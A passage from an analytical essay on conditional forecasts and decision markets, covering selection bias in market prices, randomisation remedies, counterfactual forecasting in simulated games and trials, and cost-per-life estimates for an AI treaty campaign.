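Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, so the market price of an attack if she wins is 33 cents on the dollar. Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack, so the price for him is 25 cents. Voters who followed the prices would elect Bush to make themselves safer. But if they imposed either candidate on all seven states, the attack would happen in two of them, a 29% chance. The prices differ because Kim's survival makes both an attack and a Clinton victory more likely.

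Traders have no reason to close the gap. A trader who sells the Clinton contract at 29 cents because they think the president makes no difference will lose nearly 5 cents on average. Bets are refunded in every state where Clinton loses, so only the three states where she wins affect the trader's average result. Similarly, in the earlier invented example, where coordination halved the risk of catastrophe, informed traders would still price catastrophe at 17 cents with coordination and 11 cents without it.

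Dynomight found a real market with this ambiguity in 2022. Prices on a play-money site implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. Most people would conclude that a no-fly zone would cause escalation, and Dynomight thinks that is probably right. But the same prices could also arise because a declaration would have been a sign that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and therefore more likely to do other dangerous things, such as sending in tanks.

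### Letting the prices decide

Huitfeldt's remedy is for the authorities to commit absolutely to following the market. If prices alone determine who becomes president, Kim's survival can affect the result only through the prices. He sees practical drawbacks, since the voters would have to settle on one measure of success in advance and the exchange would have to reverse many trades.

Dynomight argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because a price can reflect information that a trader lacks. In 2025 the blogger gave an example with two coins, which Hanson quotes in his reply. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it's heads. People trade contracts on both coins, and the organiser flips the one with the higher final price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and contracts on the other coin are refunded. The organiser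 reveals which way coin B lands a day before the market closes.

Coin A is the better bet for anyone choosing before the reveal, but traders should pay far more for coin B. If the reveal shows that B is the heads coin, its price will go to $1, the organiser will flip it and the traders will win. If B is the tails coin, its price will collapse and they will get a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this market on the play-money site Manifold, and *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that coin B rose to about 90%.

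The final choice in this version is still good, because everyone knows which coin is better by the time the market closes. The overall chance of heads is 59% plus 60% of the remaining 41%, or about 84%. The early prices would mislead only someone who read them as the chance of heads.

Dynomight then changed the rules so that the distortion lasts until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals coin B, and any other number does nothing, so closing and revealing are equally likely to come first. If coin B has the higher price, then in 200 runs the market closes before the reveal in 100, and coin B lands heads in 59 of those. In the other 100, the organiser reveals a heads coin in 59, where traders win, and a tails coin in 41, where they get their money back. The contract settles in 159 runs and pays out in 118, so it is worth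 74 cents, well above coin A's 60.

Whenever the market closes early, the organiser flips the worse coin. Here it is worse by only one percentage point, but the distortion can be much larger. If coin B had a 45% chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would give a price of 62 cents, and the organiser would still flip coin B instead of coin A.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain types of decision market, a trader who knows everything and has no stake in the decision may profit by deliberately causing a worse option to be chosen. The following invented example uses a kind of market that Hanson describes in *Conditional Markets*. Anyone can change the current probability, and they earn the amount by which the change improves its score or pay the amount by which it worsens it.

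Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the higher price. Policy A has a 60% chance of success and is priced at 60%. Policy B has a 55% chance but is priced at 30%. A trader who corrects B's price to 55% earns nothing, because the government adopts A and cancels the market on B. If the trader raises it to 61%, the government adopts B, the worse policy. The trader profits on average, because 61% has an expected Brier penalty 0.059 lower than 30% does.

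### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin games are badly biased. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price before news arrives that affects the decision. He advises avoiding that order. Where nobody knows when the decision will come, as in the second coin game, he would hold a separate decision market just before each time the decision could be made, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the options.

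The timing remedy also works in Huitfeldt's example if Kim's fate becomes known before the election and trading continues until the vote. If Kim is still in power, an attack happens in one of the two remaining states in which Clinton wins and one of the two in which Bush wins, so both contracts cost 50 cents. If Kim is gone, both cost nothing. In both cases, the prices just before the vote correctly show that the choice of president doesn't affect the chance of an attack.

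Timing alone is not enough if the decision-makers know more than the traders. Hanson's standard case, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is a board deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. He uses a diagram, but the case can also be shown with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shares will be worth $110 if the board dismisses the executive and $90 if it doesn't, and a 40% chance that they will be worth $120 with dismissal and $130 without. Dismissal is better on average, at $114 against $106. But if traders expect the board to know which scenario is true and act on it, the price conditional on dismissal will be $110 and the price conditional on keeping the executive will be $130.

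The prices don't harm the board, which knows the truth and ignores them, but they mislead outsiders, such as a shareholder deciding whether to campaign for dismissal. Hanson suggests that the board publish what it knows, or that people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect that information. He adds that his diagram is a worst case, and that most other arrangements he tried did not produce this reversal.

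Hanson's reply is convincing where someone can control the order of events and the flow of information, as a company might. Hanson concedes Dynomight's central point, that a conditional price is not in general an estimate of what a decision would cause. The remaining dispute is about how often real decisions meet his conditions. Manifold's newsletter takes his side, comparing the coin games to gerrymandering, a weakness that designers have to guard against but that doesn't make the system worthless. It points out that the organiser had to announce exact odds and schedule a revelation before the market closed, which real decisions rarely involve. But the bias doesn't depend on exact odds. It needs only a chance that traders will learn something relevant before the decision, and in politics they nearly always do.

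### Choosing at random some of the time

The more general remedy is to randomize some decisions. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does as they like, including following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision is made by coin flip. Traders make or lose money only when the decision is random, so it can't be evidence of anything else, and the price is an estimate of P(D | do C).

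A related method never cancels bets. It gives every option some chance of being selected and raises the payoffs on the unlikely ones, as Holzmeister and colleagues did. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always picking the top-priced option does not guarantee honest trading, whereas a partly random rule can make honest trading the best strategy for a trader who considers one trade at a time. Suppose the government in the invented example adopts the higher-priced policy 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and the market divides the payoffs on each policy by its chance of adoption. The trader now expects to gain 0.0625 by reporting the true 55%, slightly more than the 0.059 from reporting 61%. The random choice lowers the government's average chance of success by half a percentage point, because 10% of the time it adopts a policy that is five points worse.

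The chance of a random decision can be small. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market for spot-checking studies with a flat 5% chance of replication, which would multiply payoffs by 20. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to critics on the forum LessWrong, proposes cancelling the market 99.9% of the time and choosing at random the other 0.1%. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to hear you had taken.) The post also argues that existing markets already do something like this, because people in power sometimes ignore prices and act erratically. It gives the example of President Trump's tariff announcement, when share prices fell only about a tenth as much as permanent tariffs would have justified because traders expected him to back down if prices fell.

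Rare settlement makes it harder to attract traders. Someone who would spend $10,000 to subsidise an ordinary market would have to offer $10 million in a market that settles one time in a thousand to give traders the same expected reward. The post suggests that an insurer could cover this for slightly more than $10,000, since it would rarely have to pay out. Commenters objected that traders would still have to tie up money in bets that almost never settle, when they could earn interest elsewhere. One also worried about manipulation, because a company that put $1 billion into moving a price would have a 99.9% chance of getting it back. Its expected cost would be at most $1 million unless other traders bet against it on a similar scale.

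Hanson prefers to randomise only rejections, because refusing a change at random usually does less harm than making one at random. He suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept. This would give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but the estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. The market would probably also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, since otherwise the rejected group would include proposals that failed for good reasons.

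Trials of these ideas are still tiny. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets that its writer opened on randomised self-experiments. The writer ran two of the experiments, one on vitamin D₃ and one on timed work sessions, then scored the prices, and calls the resulting calculation "very bad statistical practice". Manifold users also played rock paper scissors against one opponent, choosing each move by the highest-priced of three conditional markets. They won 4–3, but random play would win such a match half the time.

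### What a market on a treaty could offer

Most of these remedies are unavailable for an AI treaty. Huitfeldt's pre-commitment would require at least two governments to bind themselves to sign or not according to market prices, and no government will do that. The United States and China also could not credibly promise to decide at random, even one time in a thousand.

Randomisation also works only for actions that the person randomising controls. A commenter on the LessWrong post wanted a market on what would happen if Apple sued them, but pointed out that they couldn't make Apple follow the scheme. Campaigners for a treaty can't make governments follow it either. The post's author accepts that the scheme can't estimate the effect of succeeding at something difficult, because success depends on luck and circumstances as well as choice. A president could at most randomise whether to propose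 a treaty, and the price would then cover all the ways China might respond. That price would be useful, but it wouldn't measure the risk of catastrophe under a treaty.

Hanson's advice on timing applies better here. Suppose the two governments have signed a treaty and the US Senate has set a date to vote on it. Traders in a market open in the last few days before the vote would already know about the accidents, test results and diplomacy that led to the treaty, so the gap between the prices with and without ratification would be closer to the effect of ratifying. The main remaining problem is that senators may have seen classified evidence that traders haven't. Governments are unlikely to let intelligence officials trade on it, but they could publish more of it before the vote.

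Using only close votes could further reduce selection effects. Hanson has suggested election markets that settle only if the result is nearly tied, so that chance more or less picks the winner. A treaty market could likewise settle only if the Senate approved or rejected the treaty by one or two votes. Dynomight's caution that a narrow election result can have effects of its own applies here too, since a treaty that barely passed might be easier for the next president to abandon. The method also helps only senators and others deciding about a finished treaty. People deciding years earlier whether to campaign for one would have only ordinary conditional prices, with all their selection effects.

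Decision markets might not have useful prices, because trades are refunded if the condition isn't met. Suppose a contract on what happens under a treaty costs 50 cents and a trader is sure that it is worth 80. The trader expects a 60% profit if there is a treaty. But if the chance of a treaty by 2030 is 5%, the overall expected profit is only 3%, while four years in a savings account at 4% would earn 17%. A 30-cent error in the price could therefore persist even if everyone noticed it. Anyone who bet on a catastrophe in 2050 would also have to wait decades and then collect the money during the disaster. Platforms have little reason to solve such problems. In *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander complains that conditional and long-range questions about policy lose out to sports betting.

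Large companies might also try to move the prices, since a treaty could cost them far more than they would lose on their bets. Hanson argues that if other traders know someone wants to push prices one way, they allow for it, so the prices are unaffected. He also argues that manipulators attract better-informed traders, who profit at their expense. The Manifold newsletter calls the claim that manipulation is no problem "completely false", and cites a study on its own site. Hanson's argument depends on other traders having enough money to bet against the manipulator, and a market that will probably refund its bets has few such traders.

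Markets could be more useful for the parts of a treaty that officials can randomise. An inspection agency that lacked the staff to visit every data centre could choose some by lot, and traders could bet on whether inspectors would find an undeclared training run at each site. Such a market would have most of the features that helped in the replication study, including a known rule and a random draw, and inspections could settle the bets within months. Companies might change their behaviour if they knew the prices, so the agency would have to keep the prices secret until the visits were over. It could then choose its other visits based on where the prices suggested cheating was likely.

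## Forecasts checked in simulated histories and randomised trials

In an election or a decision market, people can observe only one branch of a conditional forecast. Randomised trials produce both branches at once, in a treated group and an untreated group, and computer simulations produce them in turn by running the same world twice. In either case, researchers can score a forecast of the difference that an action makes.

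### A history that can run again

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) announced a programme on counterfactual forecasting. After each failure, the agencies' analysts review what went wrong and conclude that they would have avoided it if, say, they had double-checked their assumptions. That conclusion is a counterfactual forecast, and hardly anyone had measured how often such forecasts are right.

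Philip Tetlock, whose team competed in the programme, gives the end of the Cold War as an example in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*. Conservatives say that Ronald Reagan won it, and liberals say that the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Both claims depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, which neither side can observe. Tetlock compares this to a drug trial in which the researchers invent the control group's results.

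The organisers' solution was to use simulated worlds, where they could check forecasts by changing an event and rerunning the simulation. In Tetlock's part of the programme, computer-controlled civilisations played Civilization V, a strategy game in which rival peoples build cities, trade and fight. The forecasters read a "world report" with the complete history of one game, then estimated how things would have gone if something had been different at, for example, turn 100. They could not use machine learning, run alternative games themselves or read the game's code, so they knew about as much as an analyst knows about a real country.

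Chance in the game makes a true answer harder to define. If the Incas attack the Swedes in one rerun, the cause might be the change at turn 100 or luck. Running the changed game many times solves this by giving an interventional probability, which is the probability of war if someone imposes the change at that turn. Running it once with the same sequence of random numbers comes closer to a strict counterfactual, because it holds luck fixed. But once the two histories diverge, the same random numbers begin to decide different events.

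### What the FOCUS teams published

IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions in the programme's simulations and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no scores. Tetlock's team does not seem to have published its accuracy either. In 2019, while the work was still under way, Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V very well forecast poorly, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules.

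Another team, led by Charles River Analytics, had a $4.5 million contract. The company's *The “What If” Continuum* explains that analysts tend to follow a single path of reasoning, shaped by what actually happened. In *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) describe the team's remedy, a five-stage process in which people work out several possible paths before they forecast. They adapted it to five sets of challenges.

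The most informative numbers come from Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021). In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, they put people into teams of three and trained them on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego. Each team spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about three altered histories. Members first studied background material and similar cases, then drew up a causal model with at least five factors and assigned probabilities to a set of possible outcomes. Finally, they discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts.

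Widmer and colleagues tested ten ways of combining the three members' answers and compared each with a plain average. A negative number means a smaller error than the plain average's.

| What the combined forecast used | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final one | −0.0066 |
| More weight for members who followed the process closely | −0.0052 |
| More weight for members who talked more | −0.0047 |
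| More weight for members who were confident | −0.0009 |
| More weight for members who were accurate about the factual outcome | +0.0019 |
| More weight for members in whom teammates were confident | +0.0034 |

The best method kept members' first forecasts, even though they had revised them after more discussion. Widmer and colleagues suggest that people had already done most of their causal reasoning by the first forecast. The fifth row is the most relevant to forecasts about policy, because giving more weight to people who were right about what did happen made the counterfactual forecasts slightly worse. But these differences are all tiny, and the poster does not give the scale of the score or the error of the plain average. It also does not compare the teams with people who used no structured method, so it can't show that the method helped.

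### A fact revealed and a change imposed

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a similar test for language models and published the scores. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. They copied a saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic, and let the game continue. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so it avoids the selection effect that would arise if mainly successful civilisations became republics on their own.

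All nine models in that pilot predicted the altered games better when they took the change into account. Ten people also tried the ordinary forecasting questions. Their average forecast scored 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by giving every option equal probability (lower is better).

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in a later and larger study also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, paused eight Freeciv games at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times. If a civilisation captured a city in 300 of the continuations, the true probability was 30%, and the researchers could score a forecast against that rather than a single outcome. They asked 24 language models how likely an event Y was, revealed one fact X about the later game, and asked again. The correct answer the second time was P(Y | X), the share of continuations with X in which Y also happened.

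When the revealed fact should have moved a forecast by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, so on average their revised forecasts were no more accurate than their first answers. The revised forecasts typically missed the true probability by about 34 points. Some error was unavoidable because the models read a report instead of the full state of the game. But a forecaster who knew the true probability of each event and ignored the revealed fact would have missed by only about 12 points. Most of the models' error therefore came from misunderstanding the game, and only a little from mishandling the condition.

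The models did much better when the condition was a vaccination campaign in a simulated epidemic. They had to forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. Their average error was about a quarter of what it would have been if they had ignored the vaccine. The two tests use different scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but the models had an obvious advantage in the epidemic test. The report described how the disease spreads, and the question stated that the vaccine cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%, so the models mainly had to work out the consequences. A question about an AI treaty could not state the treaty's effectiveness in this way, because nobody knows it.

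The study also tested forecasts of rare events, using disasters and other developments in a simulated city. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The study's design caused some of this overestimation, because the researchers chose events they knew were rare and the models did not know this. More capable models overestimated less. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about a language model's estimate of a catastrophe that might have a 1% or 2% chance of happening under a treaty.

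### Economists, gym members and key presses

Randomised trials offer much more evidence about human forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid online participants to alternate between pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, under different incentives such as piece rates, delayed payments and comparisons with other people. They showed academic experts the results of three versions and asked them to predict the results of the other fifteen.

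The average of the 208 experts' forecasts was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, higher rank or experience of similar work were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts had smaller errors than undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. DellaVigna and Pope could use measures such as effort and confidence to identify non-experts who then beat the experts.

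A government with several options needs to know how they compare, and this is hard to predict. In a megastudy, many teams of scientists test their ideas at once on the same population. Katherine Milkman of the University of Pennsylvania and her colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain, and outside forecasters failed to predict which would work best. A later megastudy tested 22 kinds of text message reminding pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. The best message said that a vaccine was "waiting for you", which neither experts nor lay people predicted.

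*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares the scientists' forecasts with crude rules, including one that every nudge has no effect. The scientists did no better than the rules, and they overestimated how well interventions work. The study reuses the key-pressing experiment, in which the average forecast did well. Both results can hold because averaging removes errors that individual experts make in opposite directions, so a panel's average forecast can be useful even if most of the individual forecasts are not.

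The largest collection of forecasts gives similar results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses 53,298 forecasts on 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger, but it was too high. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field did not help. That fits the Active Site trial, in which virologists misjudged what novices could do, and the finding that most economists did not foresee how imagining evidence would affect beliefs.

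### Language models as forecasters of trials

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised. The models had no access to the web, and she used only studies whose results became public after each model's training data ended.

Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) so that outcomes as different as income and test scores could be compared. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD. On an IQ test, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that would be less than one point. The table shows the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. The second column covers the 538 questions for which she could subtract the error due to chance in the trials themselves.

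| Forecast | Average squared error | With chance in the trials removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Taking square roots of the figures in the last column gives a typical true effect of about 0.20 SD and a typical model error of about 0.12 SD. In most of the forecasts on the 2020 election, by contrast, the error was several times the gap between the branches. The models' 80% intervals contained about 80% of the results, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

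Vivalt's method is to ask a model for the effect directly. Other researchers use language models to simulate the participants, then compare the answers of the simulated groups. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three foreign-policy experiments on individuals and groups this way. The simulated participants responded to the treatments in the same direction as real people, but could misjudge the size of the response. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

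Training on past experiments improves the simulated answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for new studies were 26% closer to the real distribution of answers than those of the original model. However, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that realistic answers don't guarantee a realistic effect. For example, if 50% of one group and 55% of another support a policy, and the model predicts 52% for both, each prediction is within three points but the model misses the five-point difference between the groups.

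### From a trial to a treaty

Forecasters of trials know exactly what the treatment is, an advantage that forecasters of an AI treaty lack. Vivalt found that longer study plans were associated with more accurate forecasts. Even with these plans, only about one in ten of the 14,103 questions she drew from them were included in her main analysis, mostly because the published papers reported no single number that answered the others. A treaty has no comparable plan until negotiators finish the text, and governments may interpret it differently afterwards.

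Trials also resemble one another. A forecaster who has seen a hundred nudges knows that most have small effects, which is why a forecast of "no effect" is so hard to beat. Forecasters have no comparable collection of treaties that limit a general-purpose technology while it is advancing fastest. In Vivalt's data, a few outlying papers account for much of the average error, and a treaty between the United States and China would be further from the usual cases than any of those papers.

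The known biases don't give a simple correction because they work in opposite directions. Forecasters of trials overestimate effects, but people tend to change their beliefs too little when they only suppose something is true. Nobody knows which bias is stronger in a panel on AI risk, so the gap between its forecasts for the two branches could be too wide or too narrow.

The advice on choosing and combining forecasters carries over best. A policymaker should prefer a panel's average forecast to that of its most eminent member, and shouldn't give forecasters extra weight for confidence. The forecasts are also more trustworthy on whether a measure would help than on how much. That is enough to reject a harmful policy, but comparing an expensive pause with a cheap inspection scheme requires knowing how much each would help.

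A programmer could simulate a world with competing AI developers and run it with and without a treaty, but the programmer's assumptions would determine the treaty's effect. Forecasters who learned to predict that world would have learned those assumptions. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" that people who reason well in simulated worlds will reason better in the real one. He says the final test is whether they do, and the FOCUS teams don't appear to have published such a test.

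There is some evidence that forecasting errors in simulations carry over to real events. In the long Freeciv forecasts, the models gave values that results should have exceeded at most a quarter of the time, but results exceeded them 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then tested models on American measles records from 1928 to 1962, and results exceeded the equivalent values 82% of the time at 20 weeks. In both cases the models forecast too little growth. If they make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate how powerful it could become without coordination, and probably also the value of a slowdown.

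## Using conditional forecasts to value a pause or an international project

Forecasts about coordination matter most to people with a choice to make, such as a foundation deciding whether to fund a campaign for an AI treaty. The foundation needs to know how much the campaign would raise the chance of coordination and how much coordination would lower the risk of catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives the benefit. There are also two costs. The foundation pays for the campaign whether or not it succeeds, and the world pays for coordination, for example through delayed medical advances, only if coordination happens. The value of the campaign is

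*a* × (*b* × *H* − *K*) − *E*,

where *a* is the rise in the chance of coordination, *b* is the fall in risk that coordination causes, *H* is the harm that a catastrophe would do, *K* is the cost of coordination and *E* is the cost of the campaign.

### One campaign, several answers

In the earlier example of 10,000 invented worlds, the risk was 14.8% if none of them coordinated and 7.4% if all of them did. A campaign that adds two percentage points to the chance of coordination therefore cuts the risk by 2% of 7.4 points, or about 0.15 points. But the accurate conditional forecasts in that example were 16.6% with coordination and 10.6% without, so a foundation using these forecasts would conclude that the same campaign raises the risk by about 0.12 points.

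The 0.15-point reduction rests on the assumption that the campaign brings coordination to 200 worlds that are typical of all 10,000. If politicians listen to campaigners only where the danger is plain, coordination cuts the risk in each of the 200 from 40% to 20%, which prevents 40 catastrophes, a reduction of 0.4 points. If the campaign succeeds only in calm worlds, it prevents four, a reduction of 0.04 points. A campaign also can't bring about coordination that would have happened anyway, so its 200 worlds must come from the other 8,150. If they were a random sample of those, the reduction would be 0.11 points. So even a perfect estimate of the average effect of coordination can be several times too high or too low for a particular campaign.

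### Which input decides the answer

Suppose that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, that a treaty costs the world $10 trillion in delayed economic gains, and that the campaign costs $100 million. The campaign then saves about 1.2 million lives on average. Its expected cost is $200 billion, or about $169,000 per life saved, and nearly all of that comes from the 2% chance of paying for the treaty. The next table changes one input at a time.

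| Input | Less favourable value | Cost per life | More favourable value | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of coordination | 0.2 points | $170,000 | 5 points | $169,000 |
| Risk without coordination | 0.25% | $10 million | 75% | $33,000 |
| Share of the risk that coordination removes | A tenth | $845,000 | Nine-tenths | $94,000 |
| Where the campaign succeeds | Calm worlds only | $625,000 | Plainly dangerous worlds only | $63,000 |
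| Cost of the treaty | $100 trillion | $1.7 million | $1 trillion | $17,000 |

The chance that the campaign succeeds barely affects the cost per life, because it scales the benefit and the treaty's cost alike. People who dismiss a treaty as unrealistic are therefore giving a reason to spend their money on something else, not a reason to think the treaty is a bad idea. The distinction matters when budgets are limited. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends ranking policies by the percentage points of risk they remove per dollar, but shows that a budget can change the choice. A $1 million policy that removes one point is more cost-effective than a $100 million policy that removes two, but someone with $100 million to spend on a single policy should still choose the second.

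The risk without coordination has the widest range of any input, from 0.25% to 75%. The low figure is the average extinction risk given by the superforecasters who rated the conditional trees. The high figure is an illustrative risk of irreversible AI takeover if development goes ahead at full speed, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Extinction and takeover are different outcomes, but not different enough to explain a 300-fold gap. At 0.25%, the treaty costs about $10 million per life saved, which is close to the value US agencies put on a life when they judge safety rules, so it is a close call. At 75%, the treaty's benefits far exceed its cost even if most of the other inputs are unfavourable.

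The table counts the treaty's cost only in money, but delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year pause held back medicine that would have prevented one death in ten, 60 million more people would die. A 2% chance of that amounts to 1.2 million expected deaths, as many as the campaign prevents. For the pause to save as many lives as it loses, it would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points, and in the invented example it lowers it by 7.4. A treaty need not stop medical progress, though. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, would still let the economy roughly double each year, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The treaty's terms therefore affect both its benefits and its harms, and someone who thinks AI will soon transform medicine needs a higher estimate of the danger to support a full stop.

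### What slower development would do to the risk

In the AI Futures Project's illustration, risk assessors conclude that pacing American companies could lower the 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. He and his co-authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. That range is more than seven times as wide as the two points the campaign is supposed to add, so nobody could tell from such forecasts whether a campaign had worked. Kokotajlo had also changed his estimate by the time he discussed it with Lawfare.

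In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Texas A&M economist Li Gan models why slower development might help. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. The lab faces one risk for every month that a powerful model is in use and another for every step up in capability. A pause postpones the steps, but the monthly risk continues. If nobody does safety research during the pause, it adds dangerous months and raises the total risk.

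The benefit depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous to meet a cap on monthly risk, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the lab's computing power, the work takes about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, including 18 at full speed and a year of permitted delay. If safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take all 30 months and leave no time for development, so no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline. Just above the lowest productivity at which his preferred policy works, the lab does the safety research first and then develops its models, and the risk falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

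The benefit of a policy depends heavily on the starting risk. Using a companion model, Gan (2026) found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that moving some computing power from customers to safety research would lower the risk from 75% to 51% on a pessimist's starting estimate, or from 25% to 14% on a moderate's. The policy removes about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but the risk falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. Gan describes the numbers as consequences of a scenario, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

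### Wording the question

Most of these inputs come from asking people, and the wording of the questions determines whether the answers fit the formula. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) wants conditional forecasts about AI to be as precise as contracts on a betting site. His template states the condition, the outcome, the deadline, the region covered and the part that AI must play. For example, the condition might be that OpenAI releases GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without certain biosecurity safeguards, and the outcome might be an incident anywhere that kills at least a million people by June 2029 and to which GPT-7 contributed substantially.

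A treaty question on this pattern might specify that the United States and China cap every training run at 10^27 operations from 1 January 2028 until 2038. Each country's inspectors can enter the other's large data centres, and a country that breaks the cap loses its supply of advanced chips. Forecasters would then estimate the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Vivalt found that longer study plans were associated with better forecasts, which suggests that the extra detail is worth including.

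Stating how long a rule lasts is as important as stating its terms. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping the existential risk from each of three companies at about 1% a month. At that rate, their combined risk would reach about 42% over 18 months, close to the 40% in the project's illustration. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the combined risk would be about 60%.

Asking about a policy imposed immediately, with all else equal, avoids most selection effects, but comparing the answer with an ordinary forecast can still misstate the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues made this comparison for each COVID-19 policy, and they point out that the ordinary forecast of deaths may include some chance that the government adopts the policy later. In the invented worlds, the ordinary forecast of risk is 11.7%, because some worlds coordinate without any push. Subtracting the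 7.4% risk under imposed coordination gives a benefit of 4.3 percentage points, but the true benefit is 7.4 points. Forecasters should therefore also estimate the risk if the governments definitely do not coordinate.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful when they hold important background facts fixed, as Williams and colleagues did in their questions about biological safeguards. Separate treaty forecasts for worlds with and without a serious AI accident would reduce selection effects and let a foundation judge whether its campaign is closer to the 0.4-point case or the 0.04-point one.

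### Splitting the effect into steps

A single number for the effect of a treaty doesn't show which step people disagree on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a treaty against building superintelligence. The book argues at length that building it would cause catastrophe, but far less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent this or that governments must act now. In the formula, the book supports a high starting risk in much more detail than it supports *b*.

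Whether the treaty lasts deserves its own forecast, because a forecaster who answers only the general question might never think about collapse. Developers would go on accumulating chips during a pause, and Kokotajlo says that a race after a collapse might use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as one before the deal. Suppose that in the invented worlds a collapse would raise the risk by half, from 14.8% to 22.2%. A 30% chance of collapse would then cut the treaty's benefit from 7.4 percentage points to 3.0, and a 50% chance would eliminate it. Because of the danger of collapse, the AI Futures Project wants the parties to agree in advance to destroy any data centres built after the deal if it breaks down.

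Splitting a question into detailed scenarios can raise the total probability forecasters give, as it did when Tetlock asked experts about Quebec, so organisers should check that the parts add up to the whole. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes similar checks, such as confirming that the chance of war in the next three years is no lower than the chance in any one of them. It also suggests describing a policy both as the current arrangement and as a new option, to see whether a preference for the status quo affects the answers. For a treaty, forecasters could estimate the effect of signing it and, in a separate survey, the effect of repealing it if it already existed. The two effects should be about the same size unless forecasters can explain the difference. Researchers should also ask for the probability that a treaty is signed and a catastrophe also happens, since this catches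 errors that can go unnoticed in the separate forecasts with and without a treaty.

### Using nearer outcomes

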